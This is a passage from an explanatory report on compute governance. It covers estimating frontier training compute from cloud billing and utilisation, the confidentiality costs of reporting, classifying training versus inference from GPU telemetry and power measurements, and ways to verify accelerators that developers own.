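| 16-bit | 34% | 38,000 |
| 16-bit | 60% | 22,000 |
| 16-bit | 100% | 13,000 |
| 8-bit | 34% | 19,000 |
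| 8-bit | 100% | 6,500 |

The right row depends on how the provider will use the result. To clear customers, the provider should assume the fastest case. A customer that used fewer than about 14 million H100-hours, equivalent to 6,500 H100s for 90 days, cannot have reached 10^26. A typical utilisation makes more sense for picking out likely training runs. The theoretical method, which Heim and colleagues and Erben and colleagues both describe as giving an upper limit, does so only if the provider assumes the highest possible utilisation. For example, a customer that got 50 per cent utilisation out of 26,000 chips would reach the threshold, but a provider assuming 34 per cent would record 6.8×10^25 and wrongly clear it.

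In the empirical version, the provider replaces the assumption with a measurement. It can read counters on the chips, track the flow of data through memory, or infer activity from power draw. This should be more accurate, but it can still go wrong in several ways. The standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia GPU is the share of time the chip was running anything at all, so it can be 100 per cent while the chip does a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. A provider that put that reading into the formula would overstate the total threefold. Power draw is not proportional to useful work, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of chip. Developers also often have chips repeat calculations to save memory, which inflates any count of operations performed.

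Even a perfect count of computation might not match the number in a law. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving out the computation a developer uses for abandoned experiments, which a provider's totals cannot separate from the final run. Pressure to break totals down may grow. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, pre-training (the initial stage of learning from a large dataset) once took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training computation, but capability now depends much more on later training and on data generated by other models. A regulator who wanted a separate figure for each stage would need data that reveals much more than a bill does.

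Measured utilisation therefore seems worth collecting only for the few customers the provider cannot clear from their bills. Even then, the provider could let the customer decide whether to share it. A company whose chips sat idle for half the quarter has a good reason to volunteer the readings, while one that prefers to keep them private can accept the higher estimate based on its bill.

### What a total gives away

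Operations can also be counted from the model itself. Training most language models takes about six operations per parameter (weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly because developers guard the size of a model and its dataset more closely than their hardware figures. But both methods estimate the same quantity, so someone who knows the hardware total can work backwards to estimate the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens.

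A model's total training compute can reveal its approximate size. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8×10^25 operations by the simple formula. A competitor who knew only that total before the release could have applied a common rule of thumb, 20 tokens of data per parameter, and guessed 560 billion parameters. Assuming 100 tokens per parameter would have given 250 billion. The estimate is rough, and for a model that uses only some of its parameters at a time it would count only the active ones, but it would still be useful to a company planning its own next model.

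Timing is probably at least as valuable to a competitor. Erben and colleagues say that large training runs usually last two to four months, so a customer whose use jumps in January may well have a finished model by spring. The bill also shows how much the company is willing to spend. A run on 38,000 H100s for 90 days takes about 83 million chip-hours, or $165 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. A competitor could use this information to decide when to cut prices or whether to release its own model sooner.

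Some developers publish this kind of information anyway. Meta disclosed that it used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B and, separately, that it was acquiring 350,000 of the chips. These disclosures weaken the case for treating every hardware figure as a secret. But developers choose when to make such announcements, and revealing a figure three months before a release could do some damage even if it would be harmless afterward. The provider already knows the figure, so the added risk comes mainly from passing it to a regulator, an auditor or another provider.

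### Reporting less than the total

Avellar and Grunewald propose that providers report each customer's total operations to the Bureau of Industry and Security or to accredited auditors twice a year, supported by billing and utilisation records. They would limit this to customers above some level of use in high-risk jurisdictions, and they rate the method as relatively invasive. A regulator could manage with less data, though every reduction has a drawback.

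In the smallest report, the provider does the calculation and tells the regulator only whether the customer exceeded the threshold. A rival who obtained a "yes" would learn that a very large run was possible, but not how large. The regulator could not see whether the provider had assumed 34 per cent or 50, or redo the calculation if someone found a mistake, so it would have to prescribe the formula and audit a sample of the answers. It also could not combine answers from several providers to tell whether a customer's total exceeded the threshold.

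Wider bands hide more about a customer's model but give the regulator less precise information. Erben and colleagues report that hardware and model-based estimates can differ by up to a factor of two, so a band whose top is twice its bottom loses little accuracy. It also hides little. When the ratio of data to parameters is fixed, model size grows with the square root of total compute, so a twofold band widens a competitor's guess about the number of parameters by only about 40 per cent. A tenfold band widens it about threefold, which protects the customer much better. But if three providers each place the same customer between 10^25 and 10^26, the combined total could be anywhere from 3×10^25 to 3×10^26, and the regulator still doesn't know which side of the threshold it is on.

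Delay protects timing better than the other two methods do. Under half-yearly reporting, a run that starts in January and ends in March would first appear in July, perhaps after the model is on sale. Such a report can be used to check what a developer declared about the past, but it would come too late to stop the run or to help enforce the EU's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission. Reporting periods can also split a run. If a customer performs 0.6×10^26 operations in November and December and the same again in January and February, neither half-year's total reaches the threshold, so the provider would have to keep a rolling total to catch the run.

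A regulator that already receives declarations from developers could ask for even less data. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider compare the customer's account with its own records and report only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. The government would then learn nothing new about an honest developer. The EU sets a somewhat similar limit on its *Model Documentation Form*. Developers complete the form but show it to the authorities only in response to a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

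Reporting only mismatches has a weakness, because honest estimates also differ and the provider must tolerate some gap. Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than tenfold between a developer's own two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. A provider that used the same tolerance would miss a developer that understated its run threefold. The arrangement also depends on the provider wanting to find a mismatch, and some large providers have invested in the developers that rent from them.

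### Adding up use across several providers

All these reductions work best when a customer rents from one provider. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one site, so a provider needs to combine the figures from its own data centres, which it can do fairly easily. When a customer rents from several providers, none of them sees the total.

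Heim and colleagues think a well-placed threshold makes it impractical to deliberately split a training run across providers. If the next generation of models needs ten times the threshold, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to stay below it at each, and there may not be that many with enough chips. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, this argument is persuasive for a run of 10^27 but fails for one of 1.5×10^26, which two providers could share while both truthfully answered "no" when asked whether their workload exceeded the threshold.

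To close that gap, regulators need reports of smaller amounts of computing. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, argues for monitoring below the threshold in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, suggest starting at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the old American threshold. They would have providers report the rate of computing as well as the total, because a customer that moves between providers can keep each total low but still needs many chips at once. Their method relies on each provider recognising possible training on its own machines, which *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) addresses.

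The lower starting point reduces confidentiality. Under the assumptions that gave 38,000 H100s, a customer reaches 10^24 operations in 90 days with about 380 of them. Many companies and universities that don't plan to build a frontier model rent that many. A scheme meant for a handful of developers would collect records on a far larger group, and most of the extra records would concern people the regulator has no interest in.

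Seferis and Fist would replace customers' legal names with identifiers in these reports. That should work reasonably well for the customer with 380 chips. It offers little protection to the largest developers, because anyone in the industry could guess who was behind an entry for 40,000 H100s. Each customer must also have the same identifier at every provider, so someone has to match subsidiaries to their owners before the figures are submitted.

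Avellar and Grunewald compare the necessary exchange to the systems banks use to share signs of fraud. The comparison fits less well when cloud companies compete with their own customers. Sending the figures to a regulator or an independent body would at least keep them away from those competitors. Providers could go further and use secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic methods that can test whether the combined total exceeds a threshold without revealing any provider's share. The body running the test would learn only whether the total exceeded the threshold, and would ask for names only if it did. The result would still depend on every provider entering the right number for the right customer.

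## Classifying rented workloads from telemetry

A provider can't tell from the number of operations a customer runs whether they are for training or inference. To find out without opening the customer's files, it can use telemetry (regular hardware readings such as power draw, temperature and memory in use). Researchers can now distinguish training from inference well this way in the laboratory. Doing so across thousands of customers is harder, because even a low error rate puts many innocent customers under suspicion.

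### Why training and inference look different from outside

Training repeats the same cycle many thousands of times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of data through the model and measure its error. In the backward pass, they work back through the layers, calculating how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. They then exchange results and update the weights. The update needs little arithmetic but a lot of memory traffic, because the chips rewrite every weight and the running averages that go with it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) measured power with a probe outside the GPU and found that the update made training particularly easy to recognise.

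On a large cluster, all the chips usually have to finish one step before the next can start, so their power draw rises and falls together. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) model this as a cycle of about one second in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of the cycle, then their power drops by roughly 30 per cent while they exchange results. The load hardly changes from one minute to the next. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier-scale run to also show regular patterns of traffic between servers and exchange little data with the internet.

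The timing of inference work depends on when users send requests. When a prompt arrives, the chips process all its tokens together in a short burst of heavy arithmetic called prefill. They then produce the answer one token at a time. This phase, called decoding, keeps the memory busy but leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle. The serving software keeps adding new conversations to the batch and removing finished ones, so the work follows no regular pattern.

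But some inference is regular. A company that runs a model over ten million documents overnight doesn't have to wait for users, and some companies dedicate servers to prefill. Kimpson and colleagues warn that both kinds of work may produce a cycle like that of training.

A single snapshot of telemetry is not enough to separate training from inference, so a provider has to look at how the readings change over time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari ran 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte fetched from memory. About 35 per cent fell within the range typical of training. Providers can already sort jobs by whether arithmetic or memory limits them, as *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) does, but this would group much inference with training.

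Rahman and Tajdari also argue that energy use can reveal training. Because of the backward pass, training on a token takes about three times as much energy as processing it in inference, and a developer cannot train the model without that step. The physics is correct, but a power meter does not measure how many tokens were processed, and training on one million tokens uses about as much energy as running inference on three million. Total energy alone therefore cannot show which of these the customer did. The total would be more informative if the customer also declared how many tokens it had served, though that figure reveals how much business the customer is doing.

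### From a list of hardware to a doubtful case

Heim and colleagues outline a process in which a provider would first list the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise in a few types of chip and server. This step also keeps most customers out of the process.

Next, the provider collects telemetry from jobs whose type it knows. It can run or simulate the jobs itself, which exposes no customer's work, but the examples may be tidier than those from real workloads. It could instead use customers' jobs and label them according to what customers say they are running. These examples would be more realistic, but some labels might be false, and the provider would be using customers' telemetry for a new purpose. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool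 their data. If the pool included customers' jobs, a customer's telemetry would reach companies with which it has no contract.

The provider then sets rules for telling the types of job apart. A rule can be a simple threshold, such as more than a certain number of linked chips running at a steady load for over a week. Rules can also come from a classifier, a program that learns from the labelled examples which patterns go with which type. Thresholds are easier to explain to a customer who disputes the result, while a classifier can combine many weak signs.

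Once the system is running, the provider verifies the identity of anyone using the listed hardware, asks what the hardware is for, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. It follows up when the result is uncertain. Training is usually legal, so a customer who declares training and appears to be training gives the provider no reason to ask anything else. The comparison is useful for finding customers who declare inference while their readings resemble training.

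The provider can classify workloads this way only if it can get the readings. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a large academic cluster that records GPU readings every second for training, batch inference and online serving. But when a tenant runs its own driver, a cloud provider may get little more than power and temperature. The tenant could install a monitoring program to supply the missing readings, but those readings would pass through software that the tenant controls.

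### Results on the MIT Supercloud

The best-known early results come from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released telemetry from 3,430 labelled AI jobs run on Nvidia V100 GPUs. Their best classifier used seven readings from about a minute of each job and identified the right kind of neural network about 93 per cent of the time. It did much worse on the first minute than on a minute from the middle, perhaps because many jobs begin by loading data in similar ways.

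Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the figure to just over 95 per cent by summarising each job from start to finish. Some jobs used several GPUs, and the researchers appear to have split the records into training and test sets by GPU, not by job. If so, records from the same job could be in both sets, which would inflate the score.

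The 95 per cent figure, which advocates of monitoring often cite, measures how well telemetry distinguishes 26 types of network, including variants of image and language models. The labelled jobs were all training jobs, so the figure does not measure how well telemetry separates training from inference. The result does show that basic readings carry a lot of information about a workload, including information about the model's design, which a customer may want to keep confidential.

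### Nine readings a second apart

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a provider could tell from a GPU's telemetry that it is training a model. They used NVML, Nvidia's standard software interface for GPU telemetry, to take nine readings once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data going to and from the host. Taking these readings does not measurably slow the job. The readings contain no weights, code or training data, though someone may be able to infer facts about the model from them.

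The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these runs, 867 (about 62 per cent) were training, including 421 that the researchers had disguised. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers cut the readings into overlapping 30-second windows and computed 166 numbers for each, such as the average power, how much it varied, and how fast the memory filled up. They gave these numbers to a random forest, a classifier made up of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests and votes on the answer. The trees learn from different random samples of the data, so they tend to make different mistakes, and their combined vote is more reliable than a single tree.

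| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Windows from runs left out of the training data, across all nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, 98.9% recall, 3.06% false positive rate |
| A GPU model left out of the training data | 100% accuracy on eight models and at least 99.4% on the B200 |
| An undisguised workload left out of the training data | 97.6% average accuracy, for a classifier trained only on undisguised work |
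| A type of disguise left out of the training data | 95.2% average detection, excluding disguises built with knowledge of the classifier |
| A disguise built with knowledge of the classifier, and left out of the training data | 43% to 87% detection |

Recall is the share of training windows that the classifier labelled as training. The false positive rate is the share of non-training windows that it labelled as training.

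The second row suggests that a provider installing a new chip may not have to build a new classifier. But many of the programs ran on several GPU models, so a GPU missing from the training data was often running a program that was in it. The third row is closer to a provider's situation, because customers bring programs the provider has never seen. The choice of GPUs for training also matters, since a classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50 per cent on data centre chips.

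Rahman and Tajdari report 100 per cent accuracy on new, undisguised jobs when the classifier's training data came from all nine GPU models. That is hard to reconcile with the 3.06 per cent of innocent windows that were misclassified, because innocent jobs are undisguised by definition. Perhaps adding disguised training jobs to the examples shifted the decision boundary, so that more of the ordinary inference was misclassified. A provider should plan for the higher error rate until the discrepancy is explained.

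In each of five rounds, the researchers designed new disguises and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier caught every disguise it had been trained on. It also did well on unfamiliar ones, with a detection rate of at least 99.6 per cent when the disguised training ran on several GPUs. It scored lowest on disguises that the researchers designed using knowledge of how it worked. A provider would therefore want to keep its classifier's details secret, but this would make it hard to show a wrongly flagged customer what had gone wrong.

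The short window helps confidentiality because a provider may not need long recordings to classify a job. Accuracy was still 98.15 per cent with five-second windows and barely changed beyond 15 seconds. The provider could compute a score, keep it and delete the readings, but a customer who wanted to challenge the score would then have nothing to check it against.

One reading a second can also be too slow to detect the training cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a method that looked for a one-second cycle in a building's power draw found nearly every training run with two readings a second but only a third with one. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier worked at the slower rate, so it probably relied mostly on other signs, such as changes in memory and slower changes in power. Those signs may depend more than the basic cycle does on how a program is written.

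### Reading more detailed counters

GPUs can report much more than NVML does. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses performance counters, which record details such as how many bytes each small program on the chip loads from memory. It reads the counters with Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool for finding out why code runs slowly.

The purpose was different too. sept-usc's *Wave*, the public code for the paper, includes tests of whether the counters can expose a false claim about the size of a model serving users. The tests use claims 25 per cent above or below the true size. Such a check could catch a company that sells access to a large model but runs a smaller one.

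Rahman and Tajdari put the slowdown from this method at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent. A one-minute job would take between 13 and 54 minutes, so no provider could leave the counters running on a customer's machines. A brief spot check might be tolerable, since the tests in the public code generate only two tokens. But the method can bound the size of a model, which many developers keep secret. For a provider that only wants to know whether a job is training, NVML readings slow the job less and reveal less about it.

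### Why most flags could be wrong

Even with a false positive rate of about 3 per cent, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong if few customers misdeclare their jobs. Suppose a provider's customers run 10,000 jobs that they truthfully declare as something other than training, and 20 training jobs that they declare falsely. At a false positive rate of 3.06 per cent, the classifier flags about 306 of the truthfully declared jobs. At 98.9 per cent recall, it also flags nearly all of the 20 hidden training jobs. About 6 per cent of the roughly 326 flags are therefore correct.

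This happens because hidden training is rare. In the experiment, well over half of the runs were training, so most flags were right, but only about one in 500 of these 10,020 jobs is hidden training. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate must fall to about 0.2 per cent, a fifteenth of the measured rate. The provider could lower it by raising the classifier's threshold for flagging a job, but would then miss more hidden training. Heim and colleagues had warned that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake could mean reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

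Using billing records to filter out small jobs before running the classifier helps a great deal. The next table assumes that all 20 hidden jobs are large enough to pass the filter and that the error rates do not change.

| Innocent jobs left after filtering | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 306 | 20 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 31 | 20 | 39% |
| 100 | 3 | 20 | 87% |

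The second assumption may be optimistic. An innocent job that uses thousands of linked chips for weeks has several features of a large training run, so the classifier could make more mistakes on such jobs than on small ones. A low threshold for scale also reduces the benefit. Seferis and Fist propose starting at 10^24 operations, which would leave far more innocent jobs in the pool than a threshold of 10^26.

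The example also applies the false-positive rate for 30-second windows to whole jobs. An hour contains 120 such windows. Assuming independent errors, if the provider flagged a job as soon as one window looked like training, it would flag about 98 per cent of non-training jobs within an hour. If it waited until most of the windows looked like training, it would flag almost none of them.

However, the errors are probably not independent. An innocent job that resembles training in one window may well resemble it in the next, because it is still doing the same work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a classifier that another team had trained to resist disguises on a GPU that was only doing prefill. The classifier labelled every window as training, so collecting more windows would not have corrected the error.

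The number of false flags could therefore be close to zero or close to 306, depending on whether many innocent jobs each look like training occasionally or a few look like it all the time. Kimpson and colleagues combined the results from five-minute windows over a whole day and raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated runs without a dominant training job. At that rate, 10,000 innocent jobs would produce about 15 false flags, and more than half of all flags could be correct. But the simulation's innocent workload was ordinary serving and did not include the regular batch jobs that cause the most trouble. A provider needs to measure the error rate for whole jobs on its own customers' mix of work before deciding how to respond to a flag.

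### Following up a flag

An innocent customer loses some confidentiality with each false flag, because the provider has to find out why the job looked like training. How much the customer loses depends on where the provider looks first. The provider could start with information it already holds, by classifying a longer stretch of the job or checking whether the chips exchange data the way a large training run requires. This would resolve some flags without anyone contacting the customer.

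The provider's next step is to ask the customer. A customer might explain that it summarises legal documents in bulk every night, which accounts for the regular load but also tells the provider about its business. The provider could request supporting records, such as the number of requests served each hour, without the prompts or answers. Records from the customer's job scheduler, the program that assigns work to machines, would also help, but they often include job names, and a name like "model-5-final-run" reveals more than the provider needs to know. The customer should be able to remove the names and leave the times and the number of chips.

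If these answers do not settle the matter, the provider may want to see the code or files that telemetry was supposed to keep out of the check. Contracts limit this access, but under terms like Google's, a provider whose acceptable-use policy prohibited false declarations might treat a flag as sufficient grounds to review the customer's data, even if only 6 per cent of its flags were right. In the example with 10,000 innocent jobs, inspecting the content behind one in ten false flags would expose about 30 jobs from innocent customers to find at most 20 hidden training runs.

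The burden would also fall repeatedly on the same companies. A customer that normally runs batch inference will look like it is training a model every week. The provider could record the customer's explanation and stop flagging that pattern, but the customer could then hide a later training run in it. It might be better for the provider to accept the explanation for a fixed period and ask again sooner only if the number of chips or the pattern changes substantially.

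Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not show that anyone has broken the rules. The provider should treat a flag the same way and investigate before giving the customer's name to a regulator, because a false report would put an innocent company in a government file and might be hard to retract. It should also keep the investigation away from staff who sell or develop competing AI services.

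### Workloads that nobody has tested properly

The runs in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment took about 65 hours in total and averaged less than three minutes each. None used more than eight GPUs, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Frontier training uses thousands of times as many chips and lasts for months. It may well be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much, but the experiment does not establish that. The experiment also did not include a service with many simultaneous users, which is one of the most common reasons to rent many GPUs. All nine GPU models were made by Nvidia, so the results provide little evidence about Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

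Mixed workloads are another gap. A company may serve users during the day and train on the same chips at night, or run small training jobs beside a large service. The classifier gives a yes or no for each window, but the provider needs to know what share of the computing went to training. Estimating that share from the yes-or-no results introduces further errors.

Reinforcement learning is probably the most important case. The model writes many answers, a program or another model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Writing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. Developers often use one group of GPUs to write answers and another to update the weights. A classifier that examined each GPU separately could correctly label most of them as inference and still miss that the whole cluster was training a model.

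To recognise such a run, a provider would probably have to look at the connections between the two groups. The chips that generate the answers regularly need a new copy of the weights, which for a model with 100 billion parameters is about 200 gigabytes. Repeated transfers of that size would be a useful sign, but they would also reveal roughly how big the model is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more broadly that training and inference may become harder to separate as they grow more alike, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

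The current US export rule exempts recommender systems, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier doesn't identify them. It sorts jobs into training, inference and other work, and a recommender system can involve both training and inference. An operator who needed to confirm that the exemption applied would have to build and test a new classifier or rely on other evidence.

Production clusters could supply much of the missing evidence. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all train and serve their own models, so they know what those jobs are doing and could run a classifier on them for several months without involving a customer. This would give them an error rate for whole jobs on real hardware, including reinforcement learning and services with many users. A company that only rents out chips would need customers to volunteer their telemetry and say truthfully what they were running. The customers who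 volunteer may not be the ones whose work is hardest to classify.

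## Checking accelerators that the developer owns

Google and Meta train models in data centres that they own. The company with secrets to protect therefore also runs the machines, so a checker has no cloud provider's bills or telemetry to compare with what the developer reports.

False readings are easier to produce when the developer owns the accelerators, because a GPU's telemetry reaches outsiders through programs on the operator's own servers. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* describes two simple ways to cheat. The programs can report made-up readings, or they can replay real readings from permitted work while the GPU trains a model. A better classifier wouldn't detect the replay, because the replayed readings did come from permitted work.

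Checking these accelerators also carries a greater risk to confidentiality. A cloud provider already holds many of its customers' readings, but an inspector, regulator or chip vendor would be seeing the developer's readings for the first time. An instrument that the operator can't tamper with gives the checker better evidence, but it also gives an outside party data about the developer's work.

### Reports from the operator and signatures from the chip

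With self-reported telemetry, the regulator receives only what the operator chooses to send. This exposes little confidential information. It also provides some evidence, because an operator that lies for months has to invent readings that match its electricity use and chip purchases, and its own engineers may tell someone. But a regulator that expects deliberate cheating can't rely heavily on these reports.

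A chip could make the same readings far more trustworthy by signing them with a secret key that the operator cannot extract from it. Each signature would cover both the reading and a fresh random number from the checker, so an altered or replayed reading would fail the check. The regulator would see no more than it does with self-reported telemetry.

Current chips don't seem to offer signed usage readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) says that even Nvidia's H100 has no built-in sealed log, and that privileged software on the host can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Newer Nvidia chips can sign a statement about their own firmware and settings (attestation), but it does not cover how hard the chip has been working. Signed readings would also require the checker to trust the chip vendor, whose firmware is closed.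 A European regulator might trust an American vendor, but a Chinese one probably would not.

### What Nvidia's fleet software sends

Nvidia already runs a service, called Fleet Intelligence, that monitors its customers' GPUs. The owner installs a small program, the agent, on each server. According to Nvidia (2026), the agent monitors each GPU's power, temperature, clock speeds, utilisation, memory and errors. It also monitors the server's processor, disk and network use, its drivers, and its containers (the packages in which operators commonly run software).

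The agent streams its readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages, where the owner can view them on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, the service stores them for 365 days by default, and the owner can change this period. The readings don't include weights, code or prompts. But they overlap heavily with those Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used to recognise training, so if the agent takes them often enough, Nvidia could probably work out which machines were training and when. Nvidia also develops its own Nemotron models, so a developer might reasonably object to a competitor holding a year of its utilisation records, even if that competitor never looks at them.

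Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so an owner can inspect what data it sends out. An owner that wants the readings only for itself can have the agent write them to local files. Because the code is open, a dishonest operator could run a modified copy, which makes the agent less useful for monitoring such an operator. Nvidia describes signatures only for a separate integrity check, which runs daily or on demand. The GPU signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. A pass is good evidence that a chip is genuine and unmodified, but it doesn't show whether the chip is training a model.

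#### Location

Nvidia told Wccftech in December 2025 that its location technology indicates which country a chip is operating in. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates location from server telemetry and communication delays.

The delay of a chip's reply limits how far away the chip can be, because a signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip that is supposed to be across the border in Johor but is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the reply will take at least about 26 milliseconds. The operator can add delay but can't reduce it below this minimum. The chip has to sign the reply, since otherwise any computer in Johor could answer for it.

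A location check is useful against smuggling, but it would not have exposed Alibaba's reported use of chips in Johor, because those chips were in the declared building.

#### Whether an owner can refuse

When Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, it described it as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, and said that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programme that requires specialist GPU clouds outside the United States ("neoclouds") to use the software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the software will verify the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

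That description mentions neither power nor utilisation. Nvidia would still hold those readings, and a government could demand them. A tenant of such a cloud should ask its provider which readings the agent sends, how long Nvidia keeps them, and which ones an auditor may see.

The November requirement leaves the service optional for a developer that runs its own GPUs in the United States. Congress may make the location part mandatory. The Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on advanced chips, is one of three chip-security bills that could go into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). The chip industry's trade association called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff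 told him privately that the company could meet them.

### A probe on one GPU's power supply

A checker that doesn't trust the operator's software can measure the electric current an accelerator draws. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and sampled the coil's signal 10 million times a second.

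The dataset contained 930 five-second traces. Of these, 680 came from 17 open-weight models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, which each ran four tasks ten times: inference and three kinds of training. The other 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle GPU. The researchers calculated 30 numbers from each trace, mostly describing how strongly the current fluctuated at different frequencies. One random forest then separated AI from other work, and another separated training from inference.

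The two together were right 97 per cent of the time on unseen models. This result was measured on real hardware, and no one can yet offer such a measurement for a whole data centre. But each trace contained one job running in a loop, and every training trace included at least one complete update of the weights. The H200 model used is also a card with its own power cable, whereas GPUs in the largest clusters are usually modules that plug straight into a circuit board. A probe for those would have to go on the board or on the server's supply, where the currents of several GPUs mix.

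#### Comparing the current with a declaration

Kimpson used the same type of GPU and probe for a different kind of check. The operator declares what a GPU will run, the checker records the current during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm if the current looks different. The monitor doesn't need examples of forbidden work. It is an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the recorded examples at random and gives a high score to any new reading that the splits quickly separate from the rest.

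The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings and one small model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were inference and sitting idle. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson also inserted training episodes of five seconds to four minutes into a day of declared inference, and the monitor detected all 188 that he scored, typically within three seconds.

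He reports one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but 8.35 of those hours were idle. Only about 28 minutes were inference, which is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

The reference recording is the weakest point, because the operator controls the GPU while the checker makes the recording. Kimpson set the alarm threshold using 340 windows of honest work. When he added 18 windows (90 seconds) of training, the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden training runs. It still raised no false alarms, so a checker would have had no sign that anything was wrong. When the reference came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29 per cent of ordinary inference on other days.

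A checker therefore needs someone present at several recording sessions who can be sure that the GPU isn't training. That witness would probably have to look at the software, at least briefly. The developer would also have to declare each new kind of work in advance, since the alarm means only that the work is undeclared. In the experiment, ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. A company preparing an unannounced product might reveal more through these declarations than through the electrical current.

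### A meter on the whole building

A meter on the building's power input is easier to install and reveals much less about any single chip. Kimpson and colleagues developed a method that uses the roughly one-second rhythm of large training runs to find them in such a meter's readings.

The rhythm drifts as chips heat up or network links slow down, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measured how strongly the power fluctuated at each of 23 frequencies in every frame. They looked for the highest-scoring path through this grid. A path gains points for staying on strong fluctuations and loses points each time it changes frequency, so a real rhythm that drifts slowly gets a high score and random variation doesn't. A score above a threshold counts as training.

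At a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, the method detected between 96 and 100 per cent of undisguised training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98 per cent when the rhythm did not drift and 23 per cent when it drifted moderately.

All these detection rates come from simulated power traces. The model behind the training traces uses published measurements of real clusters, but the researchers designed the inference model themselves and had no readings from a real facility to test it against. In the simulation, one job took 90 per cent of the power, which would make it unusually easy to find. The researchers also measured a single A100, where the training rhythm changed the card's power by only about 0.4 per cent. The large swings come from many GPUs pausing at once, so a test on one card can't show whether the method would work on a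 building.

According to the simulation, the meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second mixes the high and low parts of the cycle, and detection falls to about a third. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every half hour is too slow.

A large battery between the meter and the GPUs could also smooth out the rhythmic power swings that the meter records. Operators have a legitimate reason to install one, because sharp swings in demand cause trouble for the grid. The checker would then need a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

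### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues tried to get information from a GPU without trusting its operator, its firmware or any sensor. Their checker sends the GPU a puzzle and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer tends to arrive late.

The tests used four kinds of puzzle. One makes the GPU search for an input whose hash (a scrambled digest) falls below a target, which occupies many of its cores at once. A second consists of steps that the GPU must do in sequence. A third uses large matrix multiplications, the operation that dominates AI work, and a fourth tests whether data is stored in the GPU's own fast memory. Each puzzle contains a new random value, so the operator can't prepare answers in advance.

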